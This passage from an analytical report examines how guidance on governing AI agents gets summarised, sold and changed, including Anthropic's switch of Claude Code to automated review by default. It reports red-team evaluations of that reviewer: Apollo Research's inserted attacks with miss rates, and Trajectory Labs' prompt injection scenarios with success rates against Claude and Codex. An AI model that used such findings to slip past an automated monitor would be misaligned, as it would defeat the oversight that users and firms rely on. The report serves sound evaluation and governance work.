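The greatest loss is in the third tier, which Captain Compliance uses to bring civil society groups, user advocates and ethicists into the development and testing of agents. MintMCP fills that tier with regulations and audit trails. These protect the firm and may help regulators, but they give no say to outsiders harmed by an agent, such as the gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list.

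MintMCP also adds two unsourced figures to the scheme, saying that the three tiers reduce governance work by 40% and that 60% of incidents trace to permission failures. It attributes a 90-to-180-day schedule to Singapore and assigns each of the four dimensions to a phase, with human accountability in weeks 5 to 8, for example. IMDA's summary contains no such schedule, and its technical measures run from development until after deployment.

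MintMCP's post accurately reproduces Singapore's recommendation on when to require human approval. But it also credits the invented schedule to the same framework, so a reader can't easily tell which of the two is genuine.

#### Gartner's 40%

In June 2025, Gartner predicted that firms would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. In May 2026, as described earlier, it forecast that 40% of enterprises would demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps.

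The two are easy to confuse because they share a percentage, a year and an author. But the first counts projects, while the second counts enterprises and is the only one mainly about governance. Two of the three reasons in the first are commercial, so anyone who uses it to argue for more safeguards has to leave those out. The argument can also backfire, because safeguards require money and staff time, and adding them to a project that is already too expensive makes it more likely to be cancelled.

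A cancelled project can mean that a firm's safeguards worked, for example if the firm tested an agent and stopped because it made too many mistakes. To use the forecast as evidence for a safeguard, one would need to know whether projects with it survived more often than similar projects without it, and whether the survivors did less harm.

### From advice to product

Commercial catalogues borrow from the guidance more carefully than blog posts do. LatticeFlow AI's catalogue, which is based on Singapore's framework, has 94 safeguard entries, but only 48 are distinct. Human approval, for instance, appears under six risks. The repetition is reasonable because one safeguard can reduce several risks, but a firm that reports 94 completed safeguards would be claiming almost twice as many as it has.

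The catalogue gives each distinct safeguard its own code, so a firm can assign it to someone and record progress. It also keeps some of the framework's less convenient advice, including that some tasks don't suit agents and need ordinary software with fixed rules. This suggests that the other summaries didn't have to lose meaning.

Vendors tend to leave out advice that gives them nothing to sell. MintMCP matches its first tier to a product that records agents' actions and blocks dangerous commands, and its second to a product that manages access. The first phase of its schedule assigns each use to a tier, with no option to decide against an agent. The six cyber agencies, by contrast, suggest asking whether a repetitive task is necessary at all, and a firm that dropped the task would need neither the agent nor the product.

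These products can still be useful, since software that enforces narrow permissions can put a well-supported recommendation into effect more reliably than a policy document can. The danger is that a firm will treat a product's features as the complete list of recommendations, especially if the vendor names the features after a government's framework.

### When a vendor changes the default

All these routes require somebody at the firm to read something and act on it, but a product's default setting can change practice at many firms in a day without that step.

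When Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026, it still called approval of every file change and command "a safe default". On 7 August it announced that, a week later, automated review would replace such approval for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. It also stopped charging users on those plans for the extra computing the review needs. In October it extended the default to most of its other Claude apps on the same plans, and promised to email Enterprise customers' administrators before their organisations switched.

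Users who had chosen another setting kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch, and administrators could lock a setting for everyone. One customer, Garner Health, used this option to give all 550 employees auto mode. But a firm that had never changed the setting had to act to keep human approval, whereas a firm that ignores a checklist carries on as before.

Existing policies can become false in this way. Hightower (2026), who writes about building software with agents, warned that a firm whose written safeguard was "the developer approves each action" would lose that safeguard on the day of the change. An auditor who read only the policy document would find nothing wrong. If the firm had used Gartner's scale, its coding agents would no longer have been at the level where a person approves every action, but no one would have reassessed them.

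DiMaggio and Powell's three reasons don't describe this change very well. The firms that switched depended on the same supplier, and were not necessarily yielding to pressure, copying others or following professional norms. DiMaggio and Powell did consider how dependence on concentrated resources makes organisations more alike. A few suppliers control the agent settings for a very large number of firms.

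#### The evidence behind the switch

Anthropic supported its decision with tests, which most checklists don't provide for their recommendations. Besides the experiment with paid testers and the comparison of flagged sessions, it commissioned two outside evaluations.

In the first, the safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the automated reviewer against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both groups, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Using unseen attacks made this a fair test of whether the improvement carried over to new ones. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the 7% doesn't show how often the reviewer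 fails in ordinary use.

In the second, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result gives little support for automated review, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks off. Nearly all the protection therefore came from the models rather than from auto mode.

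The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about automated review as a safeguard. When GPT-5.6 Sol had full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded. With Codex's own automated review switched on, 5.83% succeeded, a reduction of more than two thirds. Anthropic paid for the evaluation and had a commercial reason to show a competitor's weaknesses, but the comparison still supports the general approach of automated review, which both companies use.

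#### How the new default fits the checklists

Automated review still leaves some decisions to people. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The reviewer should never approve certain actions, such as sending a firm's code or passwords to an outside service. To carry one out, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

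The new default still conflicts with some of the advice. IMDA recommends that a person approve irreversible actions before they are taken, but in auto mode a model decides which actions are too dangerous to allow. The six agencies would never let the agent decide when it needs approval. It is debatable whether a separate reviewing model meets that condition, since it is neither the agent nor a person.

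The main government texts do not yet address the question. The six agencies' guidance and IMDA's version 1.5 both date from May, before the August tests. When the Australian Signals Directorate commented on the gym incident in August, it repeated its advice that a person should review and approve actions. That advice may still be right for an assistant that makes bookings, since Anthropic compared people with its automated reviewer only on coding. But the next versions of both texts should specify which actions a person must review, which a model may review, and the evidence for that division.

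### Publishing before the proof

There is a strong case for publishing guidance before researchers have tested it, even though many of the borrowed claims above are wrong or unsupported. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Replit's customer, for example, needed a separate database for development work. No trial was needed to know that this would keep tests from erasing live records, and waiting for one would only have left more databases exposed.

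Waiting is also less informative than it sounds, because agents change quickly. Even an excellent two-year trial might end with results about models that nobody uses any more. During that time, some firms would deploy agents anyway, with no advice or with whatever their vendors told them, while others would hold back from useful and fairly safe applications. Bengio and colleagues describe uncertainty about agents' reliability and security as a barrier to adoption, and see shared practices as a way to reduce that uncertainty.

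Early guidance can help produce the missing evidence by giving researchers a starting point for tests. Common terms would also make incident reports easier to compare, but this benefit has been limited so far because authors keep changing the terms. Labels such as "Level 3" agent or "three-tier" scheme mean little unless readers know which document they came from.

The strongest objection to early advice is that it is hard to withdraw, as the long use of forced password changes shows. Once a rule is in contracts, courses and products, removing it takes far more effort than adding it did. A weak safeguard can also take money and attention from a better one, or make people feel safer than they are.

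Some recommendations need more evidence than others. Removing a payment tool that an agent never uses takes little effort, and the firm can restore it the next day, so a good argument is enough to justify recommending it. Requiring approval for every action takes up hours of someone's time and may give false reassurance, so a government or large customer should have evidence for it before making it compulsory.

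Authors can also make their advice easier to correct. IMDA revised its framework within four months, so frequent updates are possible. But a revision doesn't change existing copies of the advice, and MintMCP's February post predates the current version by more than three months. It would help if each recommendation included a short note on its evidence and a review date, and if each new version listed any withdrawn recommendations. A firm that had learned the advice from a blog post or a course could then at least find out that it had changed.
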